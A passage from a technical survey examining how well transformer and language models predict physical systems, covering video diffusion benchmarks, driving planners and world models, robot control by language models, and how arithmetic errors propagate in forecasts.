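The network receives x and σ and learns to predict v = ε − x₀ by minimizing squared error. Suppose x₀ is 0.8, ε is −0.4 and σ is 0.75. Then x is −0.1 and v is −1.2, so x − σ × v = −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, which is the clean value x₀. When most of the input is noise, the network can predict v only roughly, so it removes the noise in small steps. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) found that an object at first has several candidate positions in each frame, and that these merge into one by about step 5 of 50. The outline of the motion is therefore set early, and most of the remaining steps add detail.

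Because these values are continuous, training penalizes a small error less than a large one, unlike in token prediction. The model also generates the whole clip at once, so errors don't build up from frame to frame as they do in a rollout. But each frame can attend to later frames as well as earlier ones, and the procedure doesn't require each frame to follow from the previous one by a physical law.

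OpenAI trained a model to write detailed captions for all of Sora's training videos, and a GPT model expands users' short prompts into longer descriptions. OpenAI did not publish the details of Sora's network, so outsiders can't tell whether any of its weights were initialized from a model trained on text.

These expanded prompts make Sora's videos harder to interpret. If a user asks for a video of a dropped glass and the language model adds that the glass shatters, the language model has already predicted the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem with a falling apple, which may fall because the video model has learned about gravity or because the prompt says it falls.

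### Text and video in one network

Cosmos 3 handles text and video in a single transformer. Each layer has two sets of weights, one for text and any images or video the model interprets, and one for the video it generates. Positions in the generated video can attend to the text, but not the reverse.

For the two larger versions, Nano and Super, NVIDIA started with Qwen3-VL, a language model that also accepts images and video. It trained this model further on about 24 million examples, mostly images paired with text, and then copied the weights into the video generator. This is weight transfer, though from a model trained on pictures as well as text.

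| Model | How it generates video | What reads the prompt | Starting weights of the video generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Next token | Frozen T5 XL | Not from text |
| Sora | Diffusion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Cosmos 3 Nano and Super | Diffusion | The text half of the same network | Qwen3-VL, trained on text and images |

### Simulated balls and the nearest training case

It is hard to tell from real video whether a model has learned a physical law, because its training data may have included a similar scene. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, therefore simulated a two-dimensional world in which coloured balls roll at constant speed, collide or fall. They trained diffusion transformers on up to 3 million clips, starting from random weights and using no text. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work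 out a ball's velocity, and generated the rest. Software then located the balls in each frame and compared their velocities with those in the simulation.

For a ball rolling at constant speed, a model with 310 million weights had an average velocity error of 0.012 within the training range. The measuring software had an error of 0.010 on the true videos, so the model was almost as accurate as the test could measure. For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times the error within it. More training data didn't reliably reduce this error. A smaller model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

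Further tests suggest that the models imitated the most similar training clips. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on slow and fast balls, with a wide gap between the two speed ranges. Given a ball of medium speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down towards one of the trained ranges. A model trained with a narrower gap mostly kept the speed correct. Another model, trained only on fast balls moving in either direction, sometimes made a slow ball reverse.

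Kang and colleagues also trained a model on videos of red balls and blue squares, then tested it with blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the generated video showed the blue ball turning into a square or the red square turning into a ball. They concluded that the models match training examples first by colour, then by size, then velocity, then shape. That order is bad for predicting motion, because an object's colour has no effect on how it moves.

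This resembles context parroting, except that the examples come from the training data rather than the prompt. The video models did worst where they had no similar cases to draw on, as the weather models did on record-breaking heat.

The video models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes by choosing four of eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and balls, and varied how many combinations the models trained on. People then judged whether the generated videos broke physical laws.

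| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The larger sets also contained more clips, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. But a commercial model trained on hundreds of millions of videos has seen far more combinations, and an everyday scene may well fall within its range. Kang and colleagues' models had at most 456 million weights and were trained on narrow sets of simulated clips, which did little to favor learning a general rule. Their failure beyond the training range therefore suggests that larger models may fail in the same way, but doesn't prove it.

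### Filmed experiments

Physics-IQ tests commercial and research models on real scenes. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes interrupted by a rubber duck. They filmed each experiment twice with three cameras. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a description of the scene, and generates the next five seconds.

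Software marks the pixels where something moves and compares them with the film. The basic measure is

overlap = area with motion in both videos / area with motion in either

Other measures cover when the motion happens, how much there is and how far the pixel values differ. Two takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so a score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the film as a second take would be.

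VideoPoet scored highest, with 29.5 when given several frames and 20.3 when given one. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8 and Sora 10.0, both from a single frame. Yet Sora's videos looked the most realistic. When Motamed and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick out the generated video from a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to chance, and 77.3% for VideoPoet.

Sora often cut to a different camera angle, so part of its low score has little to do with physics. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but with only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. The safer conclusion is that a model can produce realistic videos and still score badly. They also saw behaviour similar to that found in the simulated tests. When the model Lumiere received a video of a red pool table, it turned the table green,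 the more common colour.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found faults in the benchmark itself. Of 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected these and introduced a new score that gives each video equal weight. With v for a generated video's result on a measure and r for the second take's, the score for one video is the average of four ratios, each capped at 1:

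v / r for each of the three overlap measures, and r / v for the pixel error

If each of a video's three overlaps is half as large as the second take's and its pixel error is four times as large, it scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 4, or about 44 out of 100. The corrections changed the ranking of six newer models. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third.

*K2V* (2026) reports these scores on the corrected benchmark from November 2026:

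| System | Score |
|---|---|
| K2V with Wan2.2-14B | 55.0 |
| FLUX 3 (large) | 51.1 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| Physis-Lang with Cosmos3-Super | 48.2 |
| Physis-Lang with Cosmos3-Nano | 43.3 |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with VideoPoet's 29.5, because the new scoring formula alone raised the score of every model that Rädsch and colleagues tested. Even the best system still scores far below a second take of the same scene.

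The leading system, K2V, also divides the work between a planner, which determines the state of the scene at chosen moments, and a video model, which fills in the motion between them. *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) guided Wan2.2-14B with a sequence of events and raised its score on Physics-IQ from 38.3% to 44.9%. In such systems, part of the physical prediction takes place outside the video model.

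### What the eye forgives

A ball dropped from two metres takes 0.64 seconds to land. If a video model makes gravity 20% too weak, the ball takes 0.71 seconds. At 24 frames a second, it lands about two frames late, and few viewers would notice. But anyone who measured gravity from the video would get a result 20% too low. *Motion Without State* (2026) checks for such errors by comparing how long a ball takes to cross a generated scene with how long it takes in a simulator.

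Viewers also find many different outcomes convincing. A vase can plausibly break into ten pieces or twenty, but a forecast has to match how a particular vase broke. Some outcomes depend on details that the picture barely shows. Kang and colleagues give the example of a ball approaching a gap almost exactly as wide as the ball. A difference of one pixel decides whether it gets through, so a model can generate a plausible video with the wrong ending.

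Automatic judges don't solve this problem. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) had three models that interpret images and text pick the most physically plausible of several generated videos. Giving them more videos to choose from did not consistently improve the physical accuracy of their picks.

Even comparing a generated video with real footage is a crude way to measure motion. If a generated ball doesn't overlap the real one, the pixel error in that frame is about the same whether the ball is off by two ball widths or ten. Physics-IQ therefore can't replace measurements of position and velocity like those Kang and colleagues made.

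### Abilities without special training

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), which shares three authors with Physics-IQ, argues that video models have more general abilities. The researchers gave Google's Veo 3 an image and an instruction and examined the eight-second video it produced. Without specific training for these tasks, the model could outline objects, imitate the use of tools and solve simple mazes. It also did better than Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. This suggests that training on varied video can teach a model skills that apply to many tasks, much as training on text does for language models.

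A language model rewrites the prompt before Veo receives it. The researchers treat the two as a single system and acknowledge that some solutions probably come from the language model. Finding a route through a maze also doesn't require accurate speeds or forces.

*Apple-π* (2026) tests video models on physical laws more directly. The models generally did worse when several laws applied in turn than when only one did. With several laws, the position and velocity at the end of one stage have to carry over correctly into the next. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same. Models that combine understanding and generation in one network scored higher than video-only models. Language might have helped, but the two groups may also differ in size and training data.

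A model may also contain physical information that its videos don't show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that diffusion models' internal vectors indicate whether a video is physically plausible, even when the videos the models generate break the same physical laws. Probes revealed a similar gap between language models' internal vectors and their answers to addition problems. But recognising an impossible motion is easier than computing the correct one, so the finding doesn't mean that the model contains an accurate forecast.

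The models' ability to recognise implausible videos also varies by subject. *LikePhys* (2025) tests whether they give physically valid videos a higher likelihood than invalid ones. Error rates were lowest for optical effects such as shadows and reflections, 30–40% for simple flows such as a running tap or falling drops, and often above 70% for complex river flows. Light and shadow are common in photographs and videos, while a river's motion depends on processes at many scales.

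### What video models owe to language

The transformer design transfers well to producing images and motion, since transformers generate convincing video clips with either method. The evidence that they predict physics accurately is narrower. Without any text, Kang and colleagues' transformers predicted velocities almost perfectly within their training range, but not outside it. Scores on filmed experiments have improved, though the best systems get some of their accuracy from added planning.

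There is much less evidence that text-trained weights help. A text encoder such as T5 brings text-trained weights into the system, but it is there to interpret the prompt. In Cosmos 3, the video generator itself is built from a language model's weights. NVIDIA's overall scores for generating video from text are 80.0 for Cosmos3-Super and 79.1 for Google's Veo 3.1, but the models also differ in data, size and design. Cosmos3-Nano came fourth of the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested, so starting from a language model evidently doesn't guarantee better physical predictions. Neither comparison includes a matching model trained from random weights as a control.

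Gu and colleagues ran a controlled test of a related question, whether captions help. They trained 300-million-weight versions of VideoPoet on different tasks for the same number of steps and measured how closely the statistics of the generated videos matched those of real ones (lower scores are better). For filling in a missing part of a video, adding captioned images and videos improved the score from 1,093 to 127. Captions did not help with predicting the next 11 frames from the first five, where the score was 700 without them and 729 with them. The captioned tasks took up training steps that could have gone to prediction, which may explain the small loss.

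## Driving and robot control

Self-driving cars and robots act on their predictions, so a mistake about speed or distance can cause a collision even if the predicted scene looks realistic. Developers build three kinds of driving model with transformers. World models predict what a car's cameras will record, motion predictors forecast the paths of everyone on the road, and planners based on a pretrained language model choose the car's path. The planners are the most direct test of whether weights trained on text can predict physical systems, because some planners write positions in metres as ordinary digits.

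### Predicting what the cameras will see

The British company Wayve makes a series of world models called GAIA. In *GAIA-1*, Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023) converted video, text and the car's actions into tokens and trained a model to predict the next token. A developer can therefore generate different videos of the same street by changing the car's actions.

The next version, *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), generates video by removing noise instead. Its input is mostly structured data, including the car's own motion, the arrangement of other road users, the surroundings and the road layout. It generates matching videos for several cameras at once, in British, American and German settings. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in the United States, announced its own world model in February 2026. The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar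 readings (distances measured with laser pulses) as well as camera images.

Companies use these models to simulate events that are too rare or dangerous to stage. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it an open question how far realistic video improves a car's planning, beyond supplying extra training data. A generated pedestrian only has to look plausible to be useful as a training example. But if engineers want to know whether a car would have stopped in time, the video also has to get speeds and distances right, and video models don't do that reliably.

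### Predicting how road users will move

A motion predictor works with positions instead of pictures. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained transformers on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human drivers, with no text in the training data. Other software first converts the sensor data into a list of road users, with the position, heading, speed and size of each over the past five seconds. The model takes this list, the shapes of the lanes and the states of the traffic lights, and jointly predicts the motion of eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

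Its output is a sequence of motion tokens, 22 for each road user, or one every half second. A token represents a change from the previous step. If a car covered 5 metres in the last half second and the next token stands for +0.3 metres, it covers 5.3 metres in the next. With S for the scene and aₜᵐ for the token of road user m at step t, the probability of all eight tokens at one step is

p(aₜ¹, …, aₜ⁸ | earlier tokens, S) = ∏ₘ p(aₜᵐ | earlier tokens, S)

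Two cars that reach a junction together thus choose their next tokens independently, but half a second later each can react to the other. Training minimises cross-entropy, as it does for text. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the tokens also limit the build-up of errors in a rollout, because rounding hides small inaccuracies.

They trained 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million weights. For a computing budget C, the best model size and number of training examples grew as

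size ∝ C^0.63 and examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computation, the best motion predictor is about 4.3 times larger and trains on 2.8 times as many examples. These growth rates match the ones that Subramanian and colleagues found for weather, within the margin of error. For the same amount of computation, the best motion predictor is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which makes it easier to run in a car.

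A model that closely forecasts a recorded path may still drive badly, because the car's own actions change what happens next. Baniodeh and colleagues also tested their models' driving in 30-second simulator runs. A run failed if the car collided, or covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. As training computation increased, the models failed less often and their forecasting errors shrank. Earlier studies had found that better forecasts did not reliably mean better driving, but they compared models that differed in design as well as size.

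### Waypoints written as text

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner built at Waymo from a small version of Gemini, Google's multimodal language model. The planner receives camera video and, as text, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions. It outputs a list of future positions, also as text, with x and y in metres. The researchers fine-tuned it on recorded drives, using the path the car actually took as the correct answer. They considered special tokens for positions but chose plain text, which takes more tokens, to reuse as much as possible of what Gemini had already learned.

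The table gives the error in metres for forecasts of three lengths. MotionLM and Wayformer are motion predictors that did not learn from text.

| Model | 1 second | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionLM | 0.045 | 0.266 | 0.696 |
| Wayformer | 0.046 | 0.252 | 0.628 |
| EMMA | 0.032 | 0.248 | 0.681 |
| EMMA with extra driving data | 0.030 | 0.225 | 0.610 |
| EMMA with extra driving data and written reasoning | 0.027 | 0.203 | 0.543 |

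EMMA beat MotionLM at every prediction length but trailed Wayformer at five seconds. After training on about 203,000 more hours of driving, it led at every length. MotionLM had better inputs, including detailed maps and object positions based on lidar, so EMMA did well to beat it from camera images. EMMA's error of 3 centimetres after one second shows that a fine-tuned language model can write accurate coordinates digit by digit.

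EMMA generates up to 24 paths and keeps the one with the smallest average distance to the others. This probably limits the harm from digit errors, because EMMA would discard a path that a wrong digit put far from the rest.

When EMMA writes out its reasoning, it describes the scene, lists the objects that matter and what they are doing, and names a decision, such as keeping a low speed. This improved planning by 6.7% on Waymo's internal data. Naming the decision alone improved it by 3.0%, and describing the scene did not help. Writing the reasoning before the path rather than after it made no significant difference. The reasoning therefore doesn't seem to work like the written steps of a multiplication, which help because the model can refer back to them. More likely, learning to explain drives during training improved the planner itself.

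### What pretraining contributed

Hwang and colleagues also ran a random-weight control on nuScenes, a public dataset with about six hours of driving. The table gives errors in metres.

| Planner | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, random starting weights | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| EMMA, Gemini's weights | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| EMMA with extra driving data | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
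| Ego-MLP | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

Starting from Gemini's weights reduced EMMA's average error by 5 centimetres, or 14%. But Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's own recent motion and no camera images, beat the version of EMMA that started from random weights and came within 3 centimetres of the pretrained one. Over three seconds, a car mostly continues what it was doing, so knowledge of the world can improve predictions only slightly on this test.

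Gemini was also trained on images, so the 5 centimetres can't be attributed to text alone. Pretraining also helps more with only 18,686 training examples than it would with the 24 million in Waymo's internal dataset.

A smaller result points more specifically to language. EMMA did better at writing out lane positions when the coordinates included punctuation and words, as in "(x,y and x,y);", than when they were a bare list. This format, together with some redundant labels, improved the scores by up to 10%. Hwang and colleagues attribute the improvement to Gemini's training on language. The result is similar to that of the sky-map experiments, in which a text-trained backbone worked better when chat markers surrounded the measurements.

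### Replacing coordinates with acceleration and curvature

NVIDIA's planner, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), doesn't write coordinates as text. NVIDIA says that writing them one token at a time is inefficient and that the format allows paths no car could follow. NVIDIA also found that recorded positions were noisy enough to disrupt training.

The model instead predicts an acceleration a and a curvature κ for each of 64 steps of a tenth of a second. Software then calculates the speed v, the heading θ and the position, where a prime marks the value at the next step:

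v′ = v + 0.1 × a

θ′ = θ + 0.1 × κ × v + 0.005 × κ × a

x′ = x + 0.05 × (v × cos θ + v′ × cos θ′)

The formula for y has sines in place of the cosines. A car heading along the x axis at 10 metres per second, with a = 1 and κ = 0.02 (a bend with a radius of 50 metres), reaches 10.1 metres per second after one step. It has then turned by about 1.2 degrees and moved 1.00 metres forward and 1 centimetre sideways. A wrong acceleration changes the path but leaves it continuous, while a wrong digit in a written coordinate can make the car jump 10 metres to the side.

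During training, the language model learns these values as bins, each with its own special token, so a whole path takes 128 tokens. In the car, a separate decoder generates continuous values by removing noise, much as Cosmos 3 generates video. The backbone is Cosmos-Reason, a model pretrained on text and images and then trained on 3.7 million questions about visual scenes. The backbone's weights come partly from language, but the decoder produces the final numbers. The whole system takes 99 milliseconds, fast enough for NVIDIA's road tests in city traffic.

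Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that predicted only the path. In simulation, Alpamayo-R1 also left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These figures measure what written reasoning adds, so they provide little evidence about the value of starting from a language model.

The 2024 version of EMMA was not ready for the road because it could not use lidar or radar and needed more computation than conventional planners. In December 2025, Waymo said its robotaxi software uses one network to process camera, lidar and radar data quickly and a model trained with Gemini to interpret unusual scenes. A shared decoder turns the output of both into a path, so, as in Alpamayo-R1, the language model helps interpret the scene but a separate component produces the path.

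### From model outputs to motor commands

Robot developers make similar choices. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" and outputs the robot's next movement. For an arm, this is often seven numbers: three for the hand's change in position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

Google's RT-2 (2023) divides the range of each number in a movement command into 256 bins and outputs the bin numbers as text. Conventional software converts them back into distances and angles and calculates how each joint must turn, and motor controllers supply the force. Some later VLAs, such as π0.5, add a decoder for continuous values. Alpamayo-R1 uses a combination of tokens and decoder taken from π0.5.

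RT-2 tested how much pretraining on web images and text contributed. A version with 5 billion weights, trained on robot data from a random start, succeeded in about 9% of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The same network succeeded in about 42% when it started from pretrained weights. The gap is much wider than EMMA's 14%, probably because the robot had to recognise things that were missing from its own training data but appear often in web images and text.

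A humanoid robot usually needs another layer of control. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a common arrangement in *HomeBody*, in which a language model that accepts images decides what to do, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns the decision into movement commands, and a fast controller coordinates the whole body. They removed the VLA and had GPT Astra choose from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer. Their robot tidied an unfamiliar kitchen without training for that room.

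How much a language model can do depends on which of these layers it has to replace. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with models that predate GPT-6. The models mostly failed when they had to set the force of each motor. They did better when they wrote a controller in Python, and the best of these programs kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. With a fixed arm, the best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks by choosing the seven numbers itself. Models that supervised a VLA did far better, though usually not as well as the VLA alone.

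GPT-6 Astra improved on these results within months. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), it chose targets for the robot's movements without a pretrained motor policy and succeeded in 22.5% of attempts across 42 simulated tasks, more than any of 40 publicly available robot policies. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash did much worse with the same set-up, so training on text doesn't give every large model this ability. Astra was poor at precise movements, and the researchers stopped their trials on real robots because some of its actions were unsafe.

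The form of the model's output varies between studies. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra gives one hand movement, or up to four in a row, in spatial coordinates at each decision. In RoboDawn, a system described in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), Astra picks from a set of discrete actions, with demonstrations in the prompt. Direct control also uses many tokens. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra used about 23 million tokens per task on its own and 12 million when a pretrained policy carried out part of the work.

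### A humanoid controlled by code

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each language model worked as a coding agent, writing and running programs that operated the robot. It practised each task five times and could keep only its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

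GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Almost every model failed to load a dishwasher, with five dishes in the rack after 90 attempts, and no model had any laundry in the washing machine at the end. Astra could evidently work out a sum and move the beads to match, but handling a wet shirt or putting a plate in a rack requires continuous control of contact and grip.

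The test is weaker evidence about text training than it seems, because the models gained experience of the robot through practice and their programs did some of the calculation. The developers may also have trained the newest models for robotics. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models and found that those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots too. However, GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of beating a rival by ten. Playground believes that some companies now fine-tune their models for robots, though its public results can't confirm this.

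Language models hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every dedicated robot model, but they are still slow. On the hardest tasks with real robots, the best language model completes about one in ten, and each success takes around 30 minutes and costs around $115 in tokens.

### Why feedback makes small errors harmless

A car or robot can measure its position after every movement, so it seldom needs to predict its own motion accurately over many steps. A ten-day weather forecast, by contrast, has to run to the end without new observations.

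Suppose a planner overestimates a car's acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared. The predicted position is off by half a millimetre after a tenth of a second and by two metres at the end of a 6.4-second plan. In their simulator, Baniodeh and colleagues carried out only the first tenth of a second of each plan. The model then received the new state of the scene and planned again, repeating this 300 times in a 30-second run. For each plan, it generated 128 possible paths and chose one close to the rest, with some preference for making progress.

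Feedback also limits errors that keep recurring. If a car drifts 1 centimetre to the right at every step, it is a metre off after 100 steps. Now suppose sensors measure the drift e, and each new plan removes a fifth of it:

next e = 0.8 × e + 1 cm

The drift then levels off at 5 centimetres, where correcting one fifth of it cancels the centimetre added at each step. The car stays in its lane even though the planner is no more accurate than before.

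In one set of trials on RoboColiseum, a simulated robot benchmark, researchers stopped telling the language model how far each movement had missed its target. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the time per task from 33 to 58 minutes. The system put a block into a box in all four layouts tested when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two when it didn't. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed placement.

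Feedback only helps if it arrives before the error grows too large. A fixed arm that misses a cup can usually try again, but a legged robot can fall if a correction comes late. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each one. If a tilt doubles every fifth of a second, it grows more than 5,000-fold in 2.5 seconds. The researchers paused the simulator while the models were computing, so even the weak results for legged robots are a best case. This delay is why most humanoid robots use a fast, specialised controller for balance.

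Feedback cannot undo a collision. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs three seconds and 22.5 metres to stop, so its planner has to predict at least three seconds ahead whether a pedestrian will step into the road.

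## Whether arithmetic errors predict failure at physical prediction

Sensors let a car or robot correct its errors as it moves. A forecaster that has to run for days without new measurements depends entirely on its own calculations, and this is where language models' mistakes in arithmetic look most worrying. The argument that these mistakes rule out good forecasts has three premises:

1. Text-trained models make errors in exact arithmetic.
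2. The errors show that the models lack a reliable general procedure for handling quantities.
3. Predicting a physical system requires such a procedure.

Therefore, text-trained models will predict physical systems poorly.

Arithmetic errors imply failure at physical prediction only if "a reliable general procedure" means the same thing for both tasks. Arithmetic tests check whether every digit is right, whereas a forecast can have some wrong digits and still keep its error within the required limit.

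### Which arithmetic errors matter

Language models make arithmetic errors, though the best models of late 2026 made none on 100-digit sums and 20-digit products when they could write out their working. Measurements have far fewer digits (a thermometer reading has three or four), so mistakes in 300-digit sums have little bearing on forecasts.

The number of operations is a better reason to worry. The simple solver for the Allen–Cahn equation, described earlier, needs about six multiplications per grid point, or 84 for a line of 14 points. Suppose a model did these without written working and got 98.5% right, as GPT-5.5 did with four-digit numbers. If its mistakes were independent, it would complete one time step without error about 28% of the time (0.985⁸⁴), and ten steps about three times in a million.

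That estimate makes two doubtful assumptions: that the model follows the solver's formula, and that any arithmetic error ruins the forecast. The Llama models that continued solutions of this equation had no formula in the prompt and could not write out intermediate steps, yet on a coarse grid they predicted the next state about as accurately as the solver. An error in the last digit of a temperature would not ruin the forecast.

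### What a wrong digit reveals

Arithmetic errors may well point to a deeper weakness. Someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers of any length, given enough paper. A model whose accuracy falls as the numbers get longer seems to have learned something narrower. Some of its errors are also large. Misaligning the digits in a sum can make the answer about ten times too big, and models prompted to make forecasts have made similar mistakes of scale, such as confusing a percentage with a count.

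But many of the errors look like occasional mistakes in a mostly sound procedure. Models get difficult carries wrong at a fairly constant rate, and Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average. Qwen3-4B's vectors often contained the right digit, and the error arose only when the model converted them to text. A connector that outputs continuous values skips that conversion, so a network that forecasts through connectors might avoid this kind of error.

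Ordinary computers make arithmetic errors too. Standard 64-bit arithmetic gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30000000000000004, because neither 0.1 nor 0.2 has an exact binary form. A simulation of the atmosphere makes a vast number of these rounding errors but still works, because each error is tiny and programmers choose methods that keep the errors from building up. A forecaster with inexact arithmetic can therefore still predict well if its errors are small in the units of the task and don't grow.

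### From per cent to degrees

An error of 1.1% in a multiplication is small enough for many purposes, but it is large in a weather forecast. The average air temperature near the Earth's surface is about 288 K (15 °C), and 1.1% of that is 3.2 degrees. A forecast for tomorrow that is off by that much is poor. The height at which the pressure is 500 hectopascals is typically around 5,500 metres, so a 1.1% error is about 60 metres, twice Pangu-Weather's typical error in a five-day forecast.

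As with Chronos's bins, the size of the error in degrees depends on where the scale starts. Before the model receives a temperature T, software can subtract a reference value T_ref, and it can add the same value back to the model's answer. If the model's error is a fixed fraction ε of the number it writes, then

error in degrees = ε × |T − T_ref|

The table applies this to a temperature of 15 °C on a day when the seasonal average is 10 °C and the temperature six hours earlier was 13 °C. The last two columns assume that errors in a weather forecast double every two days.

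| What the model writes | Number | Error of 1.1%, in degrees | After 4 days | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in kelvin | 288 | 3.2 | 13 | 101 |
| Temperature in Celsius | 15 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 5.3 |
| Difference from the seasonal average | 5 | 0.055 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| Change over six hours | 2 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.70 |

With the same percentage error, the model is about 140 times more accurate when it writes the change in temperature over six hours than when it writes the temperature in kelvin. The improvement comes from the subtraction, because ordinary software then handles the large, predictable part of the temperature and the model supplies only the rest. Normalising usually also divides by the standard deviation, but this makes no difference here because the software multiplies the model's answer by the same number afterwards.

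A fixed percentage error is a simplification, because the 1.1% comes from multiplication problems and a model's errors in forecasting may behave differently. Normalising also gives little protection against rare, large mistakes. If one value in 10,000 had a wrong first digit, a forecast for a line of 14 points would nearly always contain no such error, but a global map of 1,038,240 points would contain about 100, and the next step of the rollout would take them all as input.

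### When small errors grow

If errors double every two days, an initial error e₀ becomes

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/2)

after t days, which is 32 times the initial error on day ten. An error of 101 degrees just means that the forecast is worthless. In practice, the growth stops once the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a random day from the same season would be. To stay within 2 degrees on day ten, the forecast has to start with an error of about 0.06 degrees or less. Halving the initial error gains only two more days.

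A rollout also adds a new error at every step. Suppose the existing error grows by a factor g from one step to the next, and each step adds an independent error of typical size δ. After n steps,

typical error = δ × √(1 + g² + g⁴ + … + g^(2n−2))

For a ten-day forecast in forty six-hour steps, g is 1.09 and the typical error is 74δ. In ten daily steps, g is 1.41 and the typical error is only 32δ, so Pangu-Weather benefits from taking the longest step that fits. With δ = 0.022 degrees, the forty-step forecast is off by about 1.6 degrees. If the errors all push in the same direction, they add up to 343δ, or 7.5 degrees, so a small consistent bias increases the forecast error more than random errors of the same size.

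Whether errors grow depends largely on the physical system. A hot drink cools towards room temperature. If the gap shrinks by 10% a minute, each minute also multiplies any existing error by g = 0.9, so a forecaster that adds an error of 0.1 degrees every minute in the same direction is never more than 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 degree off. Arithmetic too inaccurate for a ten-day weather forecast is good enough for the drink, a difference that general claims about "physical systems" leave out.

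### A transformer that predicts orbits but not gravity

The claim that prediction requires a general procedure can also mean that a model must learn the underlying physical law to predict well. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether good predictions indicate that a model has learned such a law.

A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million sequences of simulated orbits, with no text. Each sequence described a star with one to ten planets by listing their coordinates every week or every six months. Software sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and the model learned to predict the next coordinates in this binned form.

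The model predicted positions in new solar systems very well. One step ahead, its typical error was about 78 times smaller than the error from repeating the last known position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 33 times smaller.

Newton's law gives the force between a star of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at a distance r:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. A model that had learned this law while predicting orbits should need only a few examples to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the orbits of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. It predicted the forces at the other positions poorly.

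They then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems to predict the strength of the force, and tested it on new ones. To find out what law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

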